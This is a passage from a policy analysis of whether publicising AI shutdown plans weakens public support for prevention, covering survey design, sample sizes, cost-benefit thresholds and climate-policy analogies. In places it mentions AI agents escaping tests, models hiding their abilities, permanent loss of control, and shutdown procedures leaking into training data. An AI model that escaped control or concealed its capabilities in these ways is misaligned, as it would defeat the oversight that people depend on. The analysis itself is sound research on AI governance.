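| Opposite effects that cancel out | Any change is too small to matter | Hardly changes on average | More people think shutdown works, and an incident also seems more likely | The reliable version lowers support; the version that says it fails without prevention raises it |

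The neutral article alone could not distinguish between the last two rows, but the versions could, and the spread of people's answers might too. If the article raised support by 0.3 standard deviations for half of its readers and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the average would not change. But the variance, a measure of spread, would rise by about 9% if those changes were unrelated to people's original views.

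Real results may be more mixed than those in the table. Publicising a shutdown plan could lower support for a pause, raise support for testing, and leave donations unchanged.

### The shutdown message alone and alongside prevention

Comparing people who read only about shutdown with the control group gives the effect of the shutdown message alone. The interaction is how much that effect changes when people also read the case for prevention:

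interaction = (both − prevention only) − (shutdown only − control)

In these invented results, the numbers are average support in standard deviations, with the control group set at zero.

| What happens | Prevention only | Shutdown only | Both | Effect of shutdown alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown lowers support whatever else people read | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
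| Shutdown only weakens the prevention message | +0.20 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| The prevention message stops shutdown from lowering support | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Moral hazard can therefore exist without an interaction, as in the top row. The middle row would worry campaigners most, because mentioning the kill switch halves the effect of their case for prevention. The bottom row would suggest an easy remedy, presenting the two messages together. However, the scale itself can produce a negative interaction even when neither message weakens the other, because people who already support every policy after one article cannot score much higher after another.

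Researchers often analyse a four-group experiment by comparing everyone who read one message with everyone who didn't. For the shutdown message, this averages its effect with and without the prevention article. The result describes a public in which half of the people have also heard the case for prevention, which may not be the public the researchers want to study. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) reviews decades of argument about such designs and attributes the bias that interactions can cause to this mismatch between question and analysis, rather than to the design itself. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, looked at 27 such experiments in leading economics journals and found that 19 had ignored interactions in their analysis.

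### How many people?

Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real and a 5% chance if there is no effect. Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that this requires the true effect to be 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

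With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.1, researchers therefore need

*n* = 2 × (2.8/0.1)² ≈ 1,570 per group

An interaction combines four averages, each with its own error, so its standard error is √(4/*n*) and the number needed in each group doubles.

| What researchers want to detect | Size, in standard deviations | People per group | People in total |
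|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two groups | 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Difference between two groups | 0.05 | 6,270 | 12,540 |
| Interaction across four groups | 0.10 | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| Interaction across four groups | 0.05 | 12,540 | 50,200 |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Gelman thinks it reasonable to expect an interaction about half as large as the main effect. At that size, detecting the interaction takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect, as the table's top and bottom rows show. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half that size. If it finds a significant interaction, the estimate will be more than three times too large on average.

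A sensible plan would be to recruit 3,140 people for each of the four main groups and 1,570 for each alternative version of the shutdown article, or about 17,300 in total. At the £1.25 per person that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo paid, this would cost about £21,600, before bonuses and the survey company's fees.

The study would need fewer participants if it asked them about AI policy before they read anything, because researchers could then adjust for existing differences in opinion. If these initial answers explained half of the variation in later support, half as many people would be enough. In the 2024 geoengineering survey, the margin of error suggests that initial answers explained about two thirds of the variation. Opinions on AI are probably less settled, so the reduction would be smaller.

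The early questions might also change how people read the article, for instance by making it seem more political. Blackwell and a different team note that some such effects last for weeks, so asking the questions a few days earlier may not help. It is safer to leave the questions out for some randomly chosen participants and see whether the article affects those people differently.

Studies that measure donations or letters need even larger samples because few people donate or write. About 15% of people gave to the climate charity in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment. Detecting a fall from 15% to 13% would take about 4,700 people per group. If 2% of people wrote to Congress, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take nearly 11,000 per group.

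Testing many outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. Researchers should register their main outcomes in advance and use a stricter significance threshold if they have more than one. With two main outcomes, perhaps one combining support for testing and standards and the other measuring support for the pause, the study would need about a fifth more people.

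### Ruling out an effect large enough to matter

Researchers should also run an equivalence test, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did. This means choosing the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.05 standard deviations, and checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05.

An interval from −0.03 to +0.04 would pass. One from −0.08 to +0.02 would be inconclusive, because it includes both zero and a fall large enough to matter. An interval from −0.04 to −0.01 would mean that the article probably lowers support, but by too little to worry about. Passing would not prove that the effect is zero, as Lakens stresses in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*.

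Someone worried only about moral hazard only needs to rule out a fall in support. Ruling out a fall of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 4,950 people per group if the true effect is zero. If early questions explained half of the variation, about 2,500 would be enough, so the main groups would be large enough. But if the article lowers support by 0.02, ruling out a fall of 0.05 takes about 13,700 people per group without the early questions, because the true effect is closer to the limit.

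The choice of 0.05 needs a reason, and Lakens describes several ways to find one. Psychologists sometimes ask people whether they have changed "a little" and use the average change among those who say yes as the threshold. For mood, this was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That threshold would be far too crude for politics, where a shift in opinion that hardly anyone notices in themselves can decide a vote.

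Ideally, a cost-benefit calculation would show how far public support for prevention could fall before the lost prevention did as much harm as the shutdown plan avoids. But nobody knows how much a fall in support raises the chance of an AI disaster.

A fall in support of 0.05 standard deviations could decide a close vote. But if 80% of voters support a policy, even a fall of 0.1 leaves about 77% in favour. The limit should therefore be stricter for a pause than for safety standards.

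Another method sets the limit at the effect size that an earlier study would have had a one-in-three chance of detecting. For the 2024 geoengineering survey, this also gives about 0.05. Researchers should fix the limit before collecting data, because afterwards they can easily find reasons why the observed effect was too small to matter.

### Letting people choose between laws

In a conjoint study, people compare imaginary proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. This is closer to choosing a law than reading an article is.

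Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide a good model for such a study. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from a government or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

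Proposals aimed at safety were chosen about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly four times the gap for either of the other features. None of the proposals mentioned a shutdown rule.

A new version could vary the shutdown rule, so that some laws would have none, others would require companies to keep an off switch, and others would let the government order a shutdown. Testing before release, a pause and the enforcing agency would vary independently. If a testing requirement made a law 15 percentage points more likely to win without a shutdown rule but only 8 points more likely with one, voters would be treating the two as partial substitutes. If testing added 20 points alongside a shutdown rule, they would be treating them as complements.

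Lundgren and Tallberg tested for interactions of this kind between the features in their study and found little. Their standard errors were about 0.8 percentage points, so a study of the same size could detect an interaction as small as about 2 points. With only about 2,000 people, the number they surveyed in each country, the smallest detectable interaction would be closer to 6 points.

Their experience also shows two problems that online surveys can have. Nearly 40% of participants failed a demanding attention check, and people picked the first proposal 56% of the time. Random assignment kept the preference for the first proposal from distorting the results, and participants who passed the check gave similar answers to everyone else.

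The main weakness of a conjoint study is that it measures which combination of rules people like, not how publicity changes their minds. Someone may want both rules and still stop campaigning once one has passed. Researchers could get closer to that situation by asking half the participants to imagine that Congress has already passed a shutdown law, then asking everyone how much they want a testing law.

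### Officials and company staff

Public opinion may be a poor predictor of decision-makers' views. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also accept that their results may not apply to decision-makers.

An experiment could show AI company staff a series of imaginary models awaiting release. Each description would include the model's test results and the competition it faces, and a randomly chosen half would also state that the company has a working shutdown system. Staff would say whether they would release the model, how many more weeks they would test it, and how capable a successor they would train. The successor question would detect risk compensation that testing time alone would not show.

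Officials could read a briefing on AI policy and then allocate inspectors or choose which bill to advance. Half of the briefings would mention an existing shutdown law. If the officials who read about the law assigned fewer inspectors to testing than the others did, that would be evidence of substitution in what governments require.

Finding enough participants is difficult. Dreksler and colleagues had 178 AI researchers in the control group of their experiment on safeguards. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.3 standard deviations. Having each engineer judge ten cases would help, but less than recruiting ten times as many engineers.

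The biggest problem with a survey is that people behave differently when a real release is at stake. An engineer who recommends six more weeks of testing in a survey has no rival about to launch and no manager waiting for an answer. A company could run a more realistic test by introducing a new shutdown system to its teams in random order and recording how long each team tests its models before and after. The decisions would be real, though teams would talk to each other and might be more careful because they knew the company was recording their testing time.

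### Hearing about it for months

To study repeated exposure, researchers could send people a weekly news digest for two months and include shutdown stories for a random half. They could survey everyone at the end and again a month later.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion on AI risk at Harvard. The shift was larger among people who knew less about the subject. But there was no comparison group, so the event may not have caused the change, and the audience had chosen to attend, so the general public might respond quite differently.

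Over two months, the main threat to the study is that people drop out. If the shutdown stories frighten some readers into unsubscribing, the remaining readers will seem calmer than the original group would have. Researchers need to try hard to survey the people who leave as well as those who stay.

Researchers also can't stop the comparison group from hearing about kill switches in ordinary news. If half of that group learned as much as the digest's readers, the measured effect would shrink by about half, and the study would need four times as many people to detect it.

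### States and firms, before and after

If some states adopt shutdown rules and others don't, researchers can compare how support for prevention changes in each group. Suppose support for AI testing rises from 70% to 76% in a state that adopts a rule and from 68% to 73% in similar states that don't. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two rises, or one percentage point. Researchers could use the same method to compare the number of preventive AI laws states pass or the number of weeks firms spend testing.

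This works only if the states would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is doubtful. A state is most likely to adopt a shutdown rule just after a frightening incident, when its voters and legislators also want more prevention. We would then mistake the incident's effect for the rule's. Looking at several years before adoption can show whether the states were already diverging, but not whether a sudden scare made them diverge.

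California would be a particularly hard case because its recommendations include both shutdown powers and preventive standards, and researchers could not separate their effects. The largest developers also sell the same models everywhere. If California required an off switch, customers in Texas would probably get it too, so researchers could no longer use Texas as a comparison.

Comparing firms avoids some of this. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the revenue threshold in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Very few companies would be that close to the threshold, and some might change how they report revenue to stay under it. Researchers would also need records from before the law took effect showing how long each company tested its models. If companies start keeping comparable records only afterwards, researchers will have no baseline.

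## Is the worry a reason to say less about shutdown plans?

Even if news of a shutdown plan weakens support for prevention, governments and companies may still be right to publicise it. The plan could avert more harm than the reduced prevention allows, and people may be entitled to know about it even if it doesn't. Researchers could compare the two amounts of harm once somebody has measured them. The rest of the question is ethical, and most of the thinking on it comes from climate policy.

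### How large a loss of prevention would outweigh the benefit?

Let *q* be the share of the harm that a fallback averts on average, counting the times when it fails. If an incident has probability *p* and would do *L* units of damage, the fallback cuts expected harm from *p* × *L* to *p* × *L* × (1 − *q*). Suppose people then do less prevention and the probability rises to *p*′. The fallback does net damage only when

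*p*′ × *L* × (1 − *q*) > *p* × *L*

which is the same as

*p*′/*p* > 1/(1 − *q*)

| Share of the harm averted, *q* | Rise in the chance of an incident that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 90% | Tenfold |
| 50% | Double |
| 10% | 11% |
| 0% | Any rise at all |

A fallback can offset a large loss of prevention if it averts half the harm, but it can't offset any loss if it doesn't work.

Lean (2024), in *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application*, describes a real case near the bottom of the table. Several governments justified keeping old coal plants open or building new ones by promising to capture their carbon, which they called "clean coal". One plant was Hazelwood in Australia, the least efficient power station in the developed world, where the technology captured 0.05% of emissions. That offsets about four hours of the plant's running each year, so keeping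 it open for one extra day a year would outweigh the benefit. Lean, a philosopher, also thinks that critics often make the opposite mistake of objecting so strongly to the careless behaviour that they forget to ask whether the technology still helps overall.

Publicity should be judged separately from the shutdown system itself, because a company could build the same system and say nothing. Suppose the system would avert 30% of the harm from an incident if the company kept it quiet and 50% if everyone who might need it knew about it. The remaining harm would be 70% in the first case and 50% in the second, so publicity would increase expected harm only if it raised the chance of an incident by more than 40%. If the system works equally well in secret, publicity that weakens prevention at all increases expected harm and would need some other justification. If the news alarms people into wanting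 more prevention, publicity reduces expected harm even if it doesn't make the system work better.

### Costs and catastrophes that the rule omits

Shutting down an AI system also does damage. McEachran (2026) warned in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day work around the world. False alarms will also trigger some shutdowns. Suppose an incident has a 2% chance of happening each year and would do 100 units of damage, and a switch averts half of it. Under the rule, the chance could double to 4% before the benefit disappeared. But if disruption and false alarms do an average of 0.4 units of damage a year, the benefit disappears at 3.2%, a rise of only 60%.

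The rule also assumes that the potential damage stays the same. A developer who feels safer may build a more capable model, which could do more harm if it escaped. If the potential damage grew by half, a switch that averts half the harm would stop being worthwhile once the chance of an incident rose by only a third.

Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the rule. Suppose ordinary AI incidents have a 1.9% chance and do 50 units of damage, while a permanent loss of control has a 0.1% chance and does 1,000. Expected harm is 1.95 units. A shutdown switch averts 80% of the damage from ordinary incidents but does nothing against a system that can take permanent control. It therefore averts 39% of expected harm, so the rule allows both risks to rise by up to 64%.

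If both risks rise by half, expected harm is about 1.79 and the switch still passes the test, but the chance of a permanent loss of control rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. Someone who thinks that averting smaller accidents can't make up for that increase should apply the rule separately to the worst incidents. This switch averts none of those, so the rule would allow no loss of prevention.

### The case for saying less

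The most obvious danger of publicity is false reassurance. People who overrate a fallback may give up more prevention than it can replace. For technologies that repair environmental damage, Lean suggests that developers be honest about how well the technology works and delay inefficient versions if somebody is likely to use them as an excuse.

Honesty is easy enough to apply to AI, but delaying shutdown measures is a bad idea when agents are already escaping from tests. A switch that stops one incident in ten is better than none as long as nobody relies on it, and a company can install it without advertising it. Lean also accepts that too much fear of moral hazard can suppress useful technology, as seemed to happen in the game where policymakers held back weak geoengineering.

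That fear may come partly from leading survey questions. According to *Geoengineering*, an excerpt in Milken Institute Review from a book by the climate economist Gernot Wagner, most of about 30 earlier surveys on solar geoengineering found some moral hazard. But people without strong views tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. If asked whether geoengineering might encourage emission cuts, they would find that reasonable too.

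Officials who say nothing about the limits of shutdown also leave other people's claims uncorrected. President Trump, for example, had already told Americans that they could always stop an AI system.

A second worry is that planning for failure makes failure more likely. In *Why cutting emissions still matters more than ever*, Peeters calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy: once we assume that emission cuts will fail, we plan for the failure instead of preventing it, and then need the backup even more. Something similar could happen if Congress gave up on testing AI and so spent the limited time it has for the subject on designing shutdown powers.

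But people can plan for a failure without expecting it, as they do in fire drills, and refusing to plan has drawbacks too. In the mid-1990s many environmentalists, including Vice President Al Gore, dismissed talk of adapting to climate change as a distraction from cutting emissions. *The Hazard of Environmental Morality*, which Wagner wrote with Christine Merk in 2018, notes that Gore and many others later changed their minds, and that adaptation features heavily in the 2015 Paris Agreement. This suggests that a taboo on discussing a fallback is hard to keep up once the damage has started, though it doesn't establish that the earlier silence slowed adaptation or that ending it left emission cuts unharmed.

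### When a backup becomes an excuse

The climate argument that applies best to AI is about institutions. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, describes moral hazard as a structural process. Deep emission cuts threaten the fossil fuel business and the habits of a consumer economy. Carbon removal and solar geoengineering leave both mostly intact, so governments and companies find these technologies more attractive than cuts. In a policy brief on the same work, Peeters accepts that accurate information about the technologies does not weaken public support for emission cuts, but the danger remains because vested interests don't need the public to become complacent.

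Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, likewise expect fossil fuel interests to use geoengineering as another excuse to lobby against emission cuts. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, made such an argument in 2008, while Congress was debating a climate bill. An AI company could do the same by supporting a kill switch law, which would cost it little until an emergency, and then telling legislators that mandatory testing was no longer needed.

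The risk that a company will use its shutdown plan as an excuse for weaker prevention is a poor reason to hide the plan, though it is a good reason to distrust the excuse. The company and its lobbyists already know about the shutdown system, so secrecy would only keep the public and outside experts from pointing out that it has never stopped a copy running on somebody else's servers. Wagner and Merk conclude that moral hazard is no excuse for refusing to consider or research geoengineering.

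Peeters also argues that politicians who dismiss emission cuts as unrealistic can't consistently trust the backups, because the rivalry between countries and the difficulty of collective action that obstruct the cuts would obstruct the backups too. The same argument applies to anyone who thinks countries could never agree to slow AI but could shut it down together in a crisis. A company needs no treaty to cut the power to its own servers, so the argument doesn't cover that case.

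The main ethical objection in Peeters's work is that relying on backups in place of prevention moves risk from today's affluent decision-makers to poor people, future generations and the natural world. A developer that replaced testing with a shutdown switch would similarly move risk onto its customers and everyone else its model could reach. The people who would bear the risk can object only if they know this is happening, and the policy brief recommends telling the public more about the limits of the backups.

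Some people will object regardless of the data. Lean calls these intrinsic objections, such as the view that repairing damage tacitly permits it. Someone who thinks that no company has the right to build a dangerous AI system may feel that an off switch makes building one look respectable. Neither evidence that the switch works nor a promise to keep quiet about it will resolve that objection.

### The case for openness

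Shutdown probably works much better if people know about it beforehand, which matters a lot for the publicity test. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies must decide in advance how they will respond, and that those without the right policies "have no prayer". McEachran's advice is for organisations that use AI. They need their own plans for losing access to it, and a hospital, for example, can't rehearse for a shutdown it hasn't been told about.

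*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends comprehensive emergency protocols for such incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* describes a five-level severity scale meant to help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene. A scale like this is most useful if companies and officials agree on it before an emergency, because otherwise they will argue about the level while the agent is running.

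Being open about shutdown plans doesn't require publishing every detail. A drill has to involve the hospital and the data-centre operator, but not the general public. Some details could help an attacker, or the AI system itself, since a published procedure could end up in its training data. It would be reasonable to publish who can order a shutdown, on what grounds, with what right of appeal, and how well the drills went, while keeping the details of monitoring confidential. The legal authority has to be public in any case, because a democracy can't give an official a secret power to switch off a business.

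Secrecy could also damage trust. If people learned after an accident that officials had hidden a shutdown plan to keep them worried, they would have reason to doubt later warnings about AI, including those in favour of prevention. We can only guess how much trust would fall, and trust isn't always good for prevention, since people who trust AI companies more want fewer restrictions. But officials who want people to distrust a company should give them accurate reasons.

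Withholding the plan is also manipulative, even if it works, because it maintains voters' support for testing by hiding a fact that might change their minds. Voters may be entitled to judge the trade-off themselves, and some would judge it sensibly. Wagner points out that driving faster has advantages, so a driver who speeds up a little because of a seat belt may be acting rationally. Corner and Pidgeon also note that some scholars dispute whether such adjustments are inherently bad, or a moral problem at all. If a well-tested switch halves the damage, it can be reasonable to want somewhat less prevention.

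The comparison with drivers is too favourable, however, because drivers mostly risk their own lives. A country that relaxes its AI rules also endangers its neighbours, and a developer that takes more risk also endangers people who never chose to use its product. Voters have the right to judge the trade-off, but that doesn't entitle a developer to make it for them. This is a reason to limit what companies may do when they have a fallback, whether or not the public knows the fallback exists.

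### Stating limits and test results

The geoengineering experiments are some evidence for describing a fallback modestly, because overselling the technology and calling it disastrous both weakened support for emission cuts.

Publishing drill results might also keep people from overrating a shutdown system, though nobody seems to have tested this. A reader told only that a developer can shut down its models may assume that doing so is simple and reliable. If the developer also reported, for example, that it had stopped 31 of 40 simulated escapes and had never tried to stop a copy outside its own data centres, the reader would have a reason to want better monitoring.

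Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that on 2 September OpenAI told 31 members of Congress that its staff have half an hour to check an alert, and that it was still working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. A legislator who reads this learns that the current system depends on people deciding quickly.

Rules could stop companies from claiming more than they can deliver. For carbon removal, Carbon Gap's *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* (2023) proposes regulating companies' climate claims. An AI law could similarly bar developers from advertising an off switch as reliable without independent test results. The proposal is sensible but untested, and Carbon Gap describes much of the research on whether carbon removal delays emissions cuts as theoretical.

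### Presenting both measures together

Wagner recommends discussing geoengineering as a "yes/and", one part of a policy that also includes emission cuts. The best geoengineering experiment found no loss of support for emission cuts, either among people who read about both or among those who read about geoengineering alone, so it doesn't establish that discussing them together protects that support.

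*Beyond ‘doing both’* warns that treating carbon removal and emission cuts as interchangeable raises the risk of relying too much on removal, and worsens the consequences if removal never arrives. Anyone announcing an AI shutdown system should therefore say what it can't replace. For example, if testing is the only protection against a model that hides its abilities, they should say so.

Officials also can't control which parts of a plan headlines mention. California was considering both a shutdown requirement and auditors based inside AI companies, but the full title of Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) mentions only the "kill switch". When the state released its full recommendations in November, Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)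 mentioned both parts in its headline, while Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) mentioned only the switch. Many people read only the headline, so they may hear about the fallback but not the prevention measures that accompany it.

### Making permission depend on prevention

Even if publicising shutdown plans weakens support for prevention, a law can protect prevention by requiring companies to meet separate standards for testing and shutdown before they release a model. If a regulator required only an average score of 60 out of 100, a company that scored 40 for testing and 90 for shutdown would pass with 65. If the regulator required at least 60 on each, the company would fail until it improved its testing.

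Lean finds several models for this in insurance. Insurers audit customers, charge careful ones less, refuse those with a record of recklessness, and make every customer pay part of the loss. A regulator could inspect AI companies, give more freedom to those that test well, and refuse permission to those that have ignored earlier problems. It could also keep developers liable for any damage a shutdown fails to stop. Lean cites research linking car insurance to more traffic deaths, particularly under no-fault rules, which protect the driver who caused the crash from being sued.

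The evidence for this approach is stronger than the evidence for any choice of wording, although it all comes from outside AI. The history of deposit insurance supports oversight in general, but it doesn't test any particular rule for AI companies. A regulator would also need people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one, or companies will learn to pass the test without making their models safer.

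Governments could also favour powers that serve both prevention and emergency shutdown. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, 2025) mainly covers planned ways to restrict AI development and deals with emergency shutdown in an appendix. A government that could find and stop a large training run as part of an agreed pause could probably use much of the same equipment in an emergency. Money spent on that capability wouldn't have to be taken from prevention, though nobody has tested whether voters or legislators would agree.

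California may be the first to decide how closely to tie shutdown measures to prevention. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If legislators pass the shutdown power but postpone the independent testing recommended alongside it, a developer could comply fully with the shutdown rule and still release a model that nobody outside the company had checked.
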